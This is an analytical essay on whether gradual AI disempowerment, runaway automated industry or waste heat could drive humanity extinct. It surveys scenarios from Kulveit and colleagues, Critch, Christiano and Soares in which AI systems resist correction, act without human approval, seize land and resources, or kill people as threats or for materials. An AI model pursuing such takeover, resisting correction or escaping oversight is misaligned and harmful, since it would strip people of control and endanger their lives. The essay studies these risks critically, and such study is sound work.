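For the 2019 story to end in extinction, people would also have to permanently lose the ability to correct the systems, which probably means that the systems resist correction or that competition has favoured those that do. The systems would have to keep operating without human workers. Their goals would also have to be ones they could satisfy with no people alive, either because the goals don't require living people or because false data would satisfy them just as well.

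Even then, people would die out only if something killed them or stopped them from having enough children. Most directly, industry could expand until nobody could live on Earth, even people who grow their own food. This would happen only if every system powerful enough to prevent it either didn't care at all about keeping people alive or wasn't willing to give up what that would require.

Some proxies make that expansion much more likely than others. Reported crime can't fall below zero, so a police system could reach its target without destroying the planet. Profit and industrial output have no natural maximum, so a system that pursued either without limit would always have a reason to build more factories.

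## When the economy and the state no longer need people

An economy can ignore a great many human wishes and still keep people alive, as long as it needs workers to run it and customers to buy from it. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if it needed neither. They don't assume that any AI system disobeys its owner. They assume that machines become better and cheaper than people at almost everything, and that companies, governments and individuals respond to this much as they respond to other incentives. Their argument has six claims:

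1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on track deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
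5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A rich industry can buy favourable laws, for example, and favourable laws make it richer.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

### Why these systems serve people now

A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because she earns wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and for over a century workers have received about 60 percent of GDP. If machines do the work, her wages stop, and companies no longer have much reason to provide what she wants.

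Competition pushes firms in this direction even if their managers would rather employ people. A firm can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. The expectation that AI will replace workers speeds up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays may decide against ten years of training as a radiologist. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to hire, which gives them another reason to buy the AI.

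Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, defended the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He cited an account of why Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and those armies required educated soldiers. The Prussian elite didn't want a more powerful public, but competition forced them to accept one. Duvenaud thinks competition could also have the opposite effect, once a country can be rich and well defended without its citizens.

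Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their cousins, but he would not have that worry with automated weapons.

Kulveit and colleagues also apply the argument to culture. They describe ideas and customs as spreading from person to person, so an idea that ruined its believers used to have trouble lasting. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most ideas, an idea could spread widely even if it harmed everyone who adopted it. People might also come to favour AI systems over other people. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so strongly that the company kept it available. Duvenaud takes this as an early sign that people will campaign for AI systems to receive resources.

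Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on a healthy state to correct an unhealthy economy, because influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A successful correction can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer relies on its citizens for money, and they now depend on it for everything they buy.

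### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from the more extreme absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms, although the economy around them looks prosperous.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
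|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on investments or welfare, but most activity serves AI operations | People cannot afford land, energy or raw materials, or suppliers stop making some necessities |
| State | Elections continue and services may improve, but AI systems shape and carry out most policy | The state pursues its own survival, and people can neither understand its laws nor resist it |
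| Culture | Human art thrives in a small niche, as many Indigenous cultures in North America do today | AI systems produce culture mainly for one another and manipulate people for other ends |

Some goods could stay cheap even in the absolute case. Cognitive work would cost very little, so a family might have endless entertainment and excellent medical advice but be unable to afford a home.

Relative disempowerment doesn't have to turn into absolute disempowerment. A population with a tiny share of an enormous economy could remain comfortable indefinitely, but it would have little power to stop its situation from getting worse.

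### From lost influence to lost subsistence

Kulveit and colleagues give a very short argument for extinction. They write that disempowerment would be global and permanent and that "human flourishing requires substantial resources in global terms", so it could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar. But people can survive on far less than they need to flourish. For lost influence to kill everyone in this way, four further things would have to be true:

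- Machines, or the companies that run them, outbid people for land and energy.
- People own too little to pay the higher prices, or to live without buying food.
- Governments and charities stop making up the difference.
- Nobody else who could provide for people is willing to, including the AI systems themselves.

If any of these failed for even one large enough group, the species could survive.

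A rough calculation shows how demanding the conditions are. If keeping one person alive costs $1,000 a year, or a little under $3 a day, then keeping 8 billion people alive would cost $8 trillion a year, about 7 percent of a $115 trillion world economy. If output grew a thousandfold and food prices held steady, that share would fall to 0.007 percent. It would stay at 7 percent if land and energy prices rose as fast as output and pushed food prices up at the same rate.

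How much this cost affects people depends on their income. Suppose that after the thousandfold growth, humans together receive 1 percent of output and share it equally.

| Rise in the cost of subsistence | Cost of keeping 8 billion alive, as a share of output | How many people 1% of output would support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007% | All 8 billion, about 140 times over |
| 100-fold | 0.7% | All 8 billion, with some to spare |
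| 1,000-fold | 7% | About 1.15 billion |

In the last case nearly 7 billion people would be unable to afford food, which would be the worst disaster in history but still far from extinction. Rodriguez's lower threshold, below which she thinks survivors of a collapse would probably die out, was 8,000 people. Feeding that many would take about 0.000007 percent of output. If income were unequal, more people would starve, but the richest would live. So high prices alone could cause extinction only if people lost practically everything they owned.

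### What would make food expensive

Food prices would depend on whether machines competed with food production for resources such as land. Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people and rents for $500 a year, or $100 per person. If a company offered $500,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels, a farmer would have to charge each person about $100,000 a year to match the offer. Cheaper tractors would barely lower that price. It would fall sharply if the same food could be grown on a thousandth of the land, or if the company had an energy source that didn't use farmland.

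The economist Thomas Malthus argued that populations tend to grow until food runs short. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) applies this idea to an economy where people and machines both need resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy. Each group grows or shrinks according to how much it consumes. If machines could still multiply at an energy price that people couldn't afford, more machines would push the price up further and the human population would fall.

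However, cheap machine-made goods don't necessarily make land expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which people buy an automated good, a scarce good such as land, and everything else. Total rent on the scarce good is R = (β/γ)(M − E), where M is the economy's stock of ordinary resources, E is the amount of that stock spent on automated goods, and β and γ measure how much people value the scarce good and everything else, respectively.

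Suppose β and γ are equal and M is 100. If automation cuts E from 60 to 20, people have more left to spend on land, and rent rises from 40 to 80. But if the goods become so cheap that people buy vastly more of them, E might rise to 80, and rent would fall to 20. Song therefore rejects the general claim that AI raises land rents. The result is only partly reassuring, because automated production in the model uses no land, which excludes the company with the solar panels.

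Song also finds that people's access to the scarce good depends on what they own as well as what they earn. If people value land and everything else equally, a group's share of the land is the average of its share of ordinary purchasing power and its share of land ownership. A group with 1 percent of the purchasing power that owned half the land would use about 25 percent of the land. Rising land prices make landowners richer, so a family that owned its farm could refuse the company's offer and keep growing food.

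The family would still need protection from the state. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push old people out of large houses, and that people often approve because younger families can then move in. If land were taxed at its value to a machine economy, a farmer who sold nothing to that economy could not pay the tax.

Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, in which services get much cheaper and there is little pressure on people's land. What he calls the "scary phase" begins when the economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. A thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would take roughly 230 years at 3 percent annual growth, but only ten years if output doubled every year.

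His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space, so machines would give up very little by leaving part of it to people. Duvenaud asked whom people would make such an agreement with. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows one house at a time, whoever lives next to the trees always has a reason to clear a few more. He also imagines that the rest of society might come to see human land use as "criminally decadent", since the energy that keeps a few families alive could run millions of virtual minds.

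### Horses and oil states

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines made unnecessary. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries did the animals' work for less than it cost to feed them, and farmers planted other crops on the land that had grown their feed.

The comparison with horses supports the claim that a useful population can shrink very quickly once it stops being useful. But horses owned nothing, couldn't vote, and had no say in whether they bred. Their owners reduced the population by breeding fewer and sending many to slaughter. Horses also survived, and several million live in the United States today because people like riding them. People would have to lose their property and legal rights before they could decline in the same way. Even then, the example suggests a small number of people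 might survive for as long as somebody enjoyed having them around.

Oil states are a closer comparison because they involve human citizens. A rentier state gets most of its income from a source such as oil, so it depends less on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can become more independent of the public and use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This may be true of Venezuela in recent years, but most Saudis and Omanis are far from destitute.

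Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where many of the princes' relatives have comfortable make-work jobs but little political freedom, with Norway, which already had a strong democratic government and was able to commit to sharing its oil wealth. These cases suggest that when a state's income doesn't depend on its citizens, they can lose their political voice but usually still have enough to eat. The outcome seems to depend on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. *Position* similarly urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

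The comparison with oil states may be too optimistic. However rich oil makes a king, he still needs soldiers and officials who will obey him, and oil wells take up little farmland. AI could remove a government's need for human soldiers and also increase competition for land.

### Living on capital and welfare

The usual reply is that people don't need wages to live. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. He says he isn't predicting starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare and charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse.

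Governments could also tax the winners. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, show that under plausible conditions taxes could compensate those who lose out, even if machines come to dominate human labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, suggests that AI systems might be easier to tax than people, because people may respond to a high tax rate by working less, while an AI system may have no use for leisure.

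Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud thinks the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, though he isn't certain. He also noted in 2025 that most of the big AI companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, were still private, so an ordinary person who expected AI to succeed could not invest in them directly. If a company sells shares to the public only after most of its growth, its early investors keep most of the gains.

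AI systems might also come to own property themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that many owners will let their AI systems act on their own, because a system that waits for human approval will be outcompeted by one that doesn't. Duvenaud thinks it would be unstable to deny AIs legal rights forever if they became the most productive and persuasive members of society.

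If everyone lives on welfare from a fixed budget, one group can gain only at another's expense, and Duvenaud expects many people to become full-time activists for a larger share. The government would also have to decide who qualifies. If every new child received a full income, large families would impose growing costs on everyone else, so he and Wiblin expect pressure to restrict births.

These replies show how people could lose most of their wealth, but the aristocrats did not starve. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small rent forever. If food prices did not rise, a very small rent would be enough to live on.

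### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect people to keep earning wages too. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues from comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. A surgeon can gain by employing a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because it frees her time for surgery. AI systems would also have limited time and computing power, so they could gain by leaving some work to people.

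The principle guarantees some profitable trade, but not a living wage. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages would approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. If $200 of computing could do a clerk's job for a year, no employer would pay the clerk much more than $200.

Duvenaud adds that employing people takes effort. Few firms would hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, because supervising them would cost more than their work was worth. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if robots can do any job for a twentieth of the cost, a company that doesn't use them will go out of business.

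People would do much better if machines could never do some essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that total output is Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β, where C is the amount of thinking, P is the amount of physical work, and β is the weight of physical work in production. If only people can do one indispensable physical task, total wages remain a fraction β of output, no matter how much thinking the machines do. If β is 0.2, wages are a fifth of output, so a thousandfold increase in output would raise total wages a thousandfold.

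That protection would disappear once robots could do the task. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years but thought extinction would take 10 to 20 years, because robotics is difficult.

### AI systems that serve their users

Perhaps everyone could have an AI adviser that warned them in time. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. An adviser could tell its user which laws threatened her income and help her find others who wanted to oppose them.

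But good advice doesn't solve every coordination problem. Many people can see a war coming and still fail to stop it. Governments may also limit what AI advisers do. Most people would agree that an AI system shouldn't help build a bomb, but a government might also ban it from helping to organize an effective protest. Officials would then have systems that did whatever they asked, while the public had weaker ones.

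The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic for a different reason. He doubts that AI systems in China and America would ever conspire against humanity, and expects them to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't require a conspiracy, since checks and balances between humans have not protected monkeys, which survive largely because some people want them to. His account of monkeys is persuasive, but monkeys have never had humans working for them. If even a few powerful AI systems remained loyal to human users, those systems could bargain for their users' land.

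### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios portray society as far too passive. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adjusts. Nearly every feedback in their account makes the problem worse, and Jedlička thinks they neglect feedbacks that would slow it down, such as strikes, new laws and revolts.

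He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which could make them better at organizing than earlier protesters.

People might also react before the technology arrives. In a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Jedlička argues that people who expect overwhelming AI could likewise react strongly enough to change the technology or prevent it. He calls such a break in society's course a "social singularity".

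Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his argument. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and he accepts that their direct impact was short-lived. He also accepts that governments might suppress a revolt and end up stronger, and that some futures could still end in disempowerment.

Duvenaud's main reply is that protest works because society needs the protesters. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine rule parked in the capital and honked their horns for weeks. Once trucks drive themselves, there will be no drivers to protest this way. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would feel forced to restrict them. Wiblin doubted that international competition would be fierce enough to make governments restrict people while voters still had money and influence. The disagreement is partly about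 timing. Resistance would be most effective while the economy still relied on human workers, and Jedlička expects much of it to begin then.

Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that gradual disempowerment partly happens, and then a coup or another sudden seizure of power completes it. That last step could be violent even if the years before it were peaceful.

Jedlička's most important point for extinction may be that countries will develop differently. Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Extinction through poverty would require every country to stop providing for its people. A single country, such as Norway, that kept its farmland and fed its citizens would prevent it, unless industry elsewhere made that country uninhabitable.

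## Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable

Of all the non-violent routes, runaway industrial growth comes closest to meeting the conditions for extinction. Machine-run mining, energy production and manufacturing would have to grow very fast and keep growing after people had lost the power to stop them, but nobody would have to intend any deaths. Heat and pollution cross borders, so a country that fed all its citizens could still become uninhabitable because of factories elsewhere. A hotter atmosphere would affect islanders and hill farmers as well as city dwellers, and it would stay hot for as long as the machines ran.

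### Production webs

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told several versions of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one, companies buy software to help managers make decisions, and soon let it manage the staff directly. Companies that don't do the same lose business. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another. With robot-run factories, they can eventually build and power everything they need. Critch calls this self-sufficient network a production web.

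People benefit at first. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The web then uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, "until humans can no longer survive".

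In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with the web's payments. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, persuading one company to slow down would do little to change the economy's direction.

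Oxygen is the least likely of these resources to run out. The atmosphere contains more than a million billion tonnes of it, and burning all the coal, oil and gas thought to exist would use only about 2 percent. Farmland is much more vulnerable, because every mine or solar farm built on it takes some away.

It is less clear why the companies would keep producing once production no longer benefited their owners. A system that served its shareholders faithfully would try to keep them fed. A board might tell its system to act without consulting it, because consultation was slow and rivals had given it up, and the system might then make many decisions the board would regret. But a system that predicted that its owners would soon starve and did nothing would be misaligned in the ordinary sense. The scenario therefore seems to require either misaligned systems or powerful people who accept the outcome.

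### Industrial dehumanization

Critch expects some powerful people to accept it. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) describes industrial dehumanization, the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. Critch puts the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 at about 85 percent. This is the sum of a 35 percent chance that people fatally lose control of one of the first AI systems able to do all human work, and a 50 percent chance that they survive that stage but gradually cede control afterwards. By these figures, people who survive the first stage have less than a one in four chance of surviving the second.

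The second figure depends on what Critch calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, are willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He expects a similar share of humanity to tolerate an economy without people, and to gain power from it until they die too. Their AI systems could obey them perfectly, so better methods of controlling AI would not solve the problem.

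This is thin evidence for such a high number. A developer who shrugs off extinction in conversation might feel differently if his own children were short of food. A commenter on Critch's essay points out that the people who hold most economic and political power would strongly oppose extinction. If the process took years, AI could also help them see it coming and agree on a response. Another commenter argues that technology this advanced would probably give somebody a quicker way to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. Critch agrees about extinctions completed within a decade, but thinks the slower process could finish by 2050. His 50 percent also includes deaths from armed conflict, so only part of it concerns non-violent failure.

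Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Successful businesses would then have a commercial interest in keeping people alive, and would lobby for laws to that end. He accepts that this could work only while people still had some economic or political power.

### Extinction that nobody intends

Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides by who, if anyone, intends the killing: no one, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. In their example of an unintentional omnicide, robots gain legal rights and take over most jobs from about 2030. Soon they also make up most of the world's customers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. People protest but lack the money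 and votes to change anything. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people have died of hunger or other side effects.

In the story, the machines kill rioters "as pests", but the starvation is a side effect. The example of omnicide by AI systems ends instead with the systems, which no longer need workers, harvesting all living things, including people, for materials and fuel.

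In the starvation scenario, most of the remaining humans die, but not all. A fishing community on an island too small for a solar farm might be largely unaffected by the end of farming elsewhere. To kill everyone, the machine economy would also have to change something the islanders couldn't avoid, such as the temperature.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Today this heat barely affects the climate. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate humanity's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat grows with energy use, even if no power station emits carbon.

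The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy. Waste heat equal to 10 percent of the absorbed sunlight would therefore require about 600 times today's energy use. The planet would have to warm up until it radiated the extra heat into space. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the proportional rise would be:

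ΔT/T = (1 + 0.10)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.024

This gives about 6 °C of warming when applied to 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates. Balbi and Lingam apply it to the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and get about 7 °C. Neither figure includes feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably increase the warming.

The table uses their method to show how long growth would take to reach three levels of warming.

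| Surface warming | Energy use compared with today | At 2% annual growth | At 10% | At 30% | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 600 times | 320 years | 67 years | 24 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | 1,060 times | 350 years | 73 years | 27 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | 4,300 times | 420 years | 88 years | 32 years | 12 years |

Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, people would have centuries to respond to the waste heat. If energy use doubled every year, they would have almost no time, because waste heat would go from adding less than 1 °C to adding 7 °C in just over three years. The oceans would delay some of the warming, but the delay would also make the problem harder to notice in time.

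Growth this fast may be physically possible. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast the whole economy could double if robots did all the work, including building more robots. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With American production methods from 2017, the economy could double in about a year, or closer to two without fossil fuels. Today's economy can't grow this fast because new factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

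Binder expects a slower start, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in two more. If energy use followed that path and then doubled every one to two years, it would reach 600 times today's level in roughly 13 to 21 years. These figures describe how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work and owners reinvested nearly everything. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A forum post sharing it comments that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

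### Why solar power adds less heat

The calculation so far assumes nuclear power or another source that releases heat the Earth would not otherwise receive. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a field that reflects 20 of them and absorbs 80. A solar panel on the same spot might reflect 5 and absorb 95, turning 20 of those into electricity. All 95 units eventually become heat, including the electricity, but 80 would have done so without the panel, so the panel adds 15 units of heat. A nuclear power station that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add 60 units to supply the same 20 units of electricity.

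Heating from solar panels on Earth also has an upper limit. Covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C before feedbacks, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. Panels or mirrors in space that sent energy down to Earth could exceed this limit, because they would collect sunlight that would otherwise miss the planet.

But ground-based solar panels of ordinary efficiency covering all the world's land would supply only about 300 times today's energy use. A solar-powered industry would therefore run out of land well before it reached 600 times, and people would lose their farmland long before the heat became unbearable.

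### Where people could survive the heat

People overheat and die when the air is so hot and humid that sweat can no longer cool them. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people. Billions might die at either level, but neither would necessarily cause extinction. After 12 °C of warming, much of Siberia, northern Canada and the high mountains could still be cool enough to live in. Survivors might have to compete with the machines for these places, since cooling computers takes less energy in cold air.

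Warming of 42 °C would raise the average surface temperature to about 57 °C, and the planet could begin to lose much of its water. Almost nobody could live outdoors. The interior of Antarctica, which now averages around −50 °C, might be one of the last tolerable places.

Everywhere else, people would need shelters. Digging would help only for a while, because the ground a few metres down eventually reaches the average surface temperature. A shelter would need powered cooling, clean water and food grown indoors. If growing one person's food under lamps takes about 10 kilowatts, feeding 8,000 people (Rodriguez's lower threshold for surviving a collapse) would take about 80 megawatts, which a small power station could supply.

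Maintaining the shelter would be much harder. The residents would have to repair the cooling system for decades or centuries without spare parts from outside factories, and one long breakdown could kill them all. But unlike greenhouse warming, waste heat stops when the machines do. The surface would then cool over years and decades, so the shelter would only have to outlast the industry by a little.

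### Would industry stay on Earth?

Industry might move into space before it overheated the planet. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 80,000 Hours interview with a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, describes waste heat as the hardest physical limit to engineer around on Earth. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. Computers in orbit could send their results back, so there would be little need to keep them on Earth.

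Moving industry into space even slightly earlier would greatly reduce the warming. If industry on Earth stopped growing at 150 times today's energy use, waste heat would add less than 2 °C. But 600 times is only two doublings away, and at Binder's fastest growth rate, a two-year delay in building orbital factories would be enough to reach it. Companies would also have little reason to move while another factory on Earth was cheaper than one in space, unless somebody charged them for the harm their heat did to people.

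### Who could set a limit?

Binder doubts that governments could stop an industrial explosion. If one US state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would welcome them, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. But his argument is about banning all automated growth, and a limit on waste heat would be much easier to accept, since every country could become far richer before reaching it and could keep growing in space. The limit would also be easier to enforce, because nobody can hide an industry that gives off a noticeable fraction of the heat the Earth receives from the Sun.

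AI systems might face the same choice if people had already lost control. Protecting farmland would put them at little disadvantage. If growth depends on how much a company reinvests, one that spent 1 percent of its output preserving land for people would be only about 7 percent smaller than its rivals after they had doubled in size ten times. But one company's restraint would do almost nothing to limit heat while the others expanded. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks even a very slight concern for people could be enough for AI systems to keep them alive, but he makes an exception for systems in an industrial race they cannot coordinate to slow down.

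Critch's stories don't show that such coordination would fail. In the fastest one, automated companies cover the planet with factories that build more factories, but the three leading companies agree to divide the Earth to avoid a conflict. Systems that can make that agreement could probably also agree to limit their heat. People die in this story mainly because none of the three companies cares enough about them to propose a limit.

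People might also resist before the damage became fatal. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that humans are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them, because they would fight back. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. Resistance could succeed and stop the growth. If it failed but still threatened the machines, they would have a reason to kill people deliberately, and the extinction would no longer be non-violent. The production web scenario avoids this problem only because people lose the means to fight while they are still comfortable. That is plausible if people lose control slowly and growth is then very fast, but less so if the land and water deteriorate over decades while people still run armies and power stations.

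Finally, for humanity to go extinct this way, there would have to be nobody willing and able to protect even a few thousand people, although feeding 8,000 in a shelter would take less than a hundred-millionth of the energy used by an industry large enough to warm the planet by 7 °C. People would also have to be unable to build a lasting shelter for themselves.

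## Whether AI systems in control would keep humans alive

A few thousand people could survive runaway industrial growth if someone with power chose to protect them. Once AI systems hold effectively all power, however they got it, only they can make that choice. Much of the debate about what they would choose goes back to a 2023 exchange between Christiano and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

### Why indifference might be enough

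In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares imagines a system that is indifferent to people but has goals it can always pursue better with more resources. He thinks such a system would have several reasons to go out of its way to kill us, while some people expect it to leave us alone because they think it would have none.

One reason AI systems might not keep humans alive is their demand for energy. Soares recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning all the life on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as that area receives from the Sun in a day. A system could use that energy to launch its spacecraft sooner, and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. The Sun offers vastly more energy, but a system could use both sources. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, called a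 Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze.

Human bodies also contain useful materials. People might have some value as trading partners, but Soares expects a capable enough system to turn their atoms into better trading partners. People who have built one superintelligence could also build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than detecting and stopping every attempt. Of these deaths, only those on a frozen or stripped planet would count as non-violent.

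*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes the common argument that AI systems in control of the solar system would spare the Earth because they would have no need for it. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion, which he wouldn't send to a stranger just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky also argues that people couldn't trade for the sunlight, because that would be like trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77 when he can get cookies for much less elsewhere.

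Yudkowsky is right that being able to afford something is not a reason to do it. But people do spend $77 on things they care about, so the analogy leaves open whether an AI system would care about people. Soares accepts that his own argument also applies only to a system that doesn't care about people at all, and he needs a separate argument that AI systems wouldn't care.

### What it would cost to spare people

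In his reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that an AI system could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most human societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including helping aliens and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Other estimates of the resources that people need are also tiny. The philosopher William MacAskill gives one in the discussion of Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*

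| What people would receive | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that now reaches the Earth (Yudkowsky) | 1 part in 2 billion of the Sun's output |
| Everything present-day civilization uses (MacAskill) | 1 part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources |
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion bodies (from Yudkowsky's figures) | 1 part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output |

The last figure covers only the energy people's bodies use. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take about 100 times as much, which is still only 1 part in 5 trillion.

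Keeping humans alive would mainly delay the AI systems. If they built industry as fast as they could, they would wreck the human habitat, so they would have to slow down or first move people into shelters. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay them by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach as a result. Saving people only as uploads might reduce those resources by a trillionth.

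Christiano thinks dealing with the threat of a rival would take just as few resources. In his view, even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another participant in the exchange adds that guarding each person with several superintelligent systems would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

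If these figures are roughly right, a system's very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh anything it could gain from our resources. Christiano therefore put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50 percent rather than 99 percent.

### How people might die anyway

Christiano considers competition between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. AI systems as a whole gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but a single system that did so could take a much larger share at its rivals' expense. The size of this advantage depends on how fast they are growing. If output doubles every year, a month's pause leaves a system about 6 percent smaller than its rivals, which might make it lose a close war but would hardly ruin it. If output doubles every week, the same pause leaves it about 95 percent smaller. Such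 a race would be non-violent if nobody fought, but a war between AI systems would be violent even if people died only as bystanders.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could win quickly. One commenter adds that several systems could agree to divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

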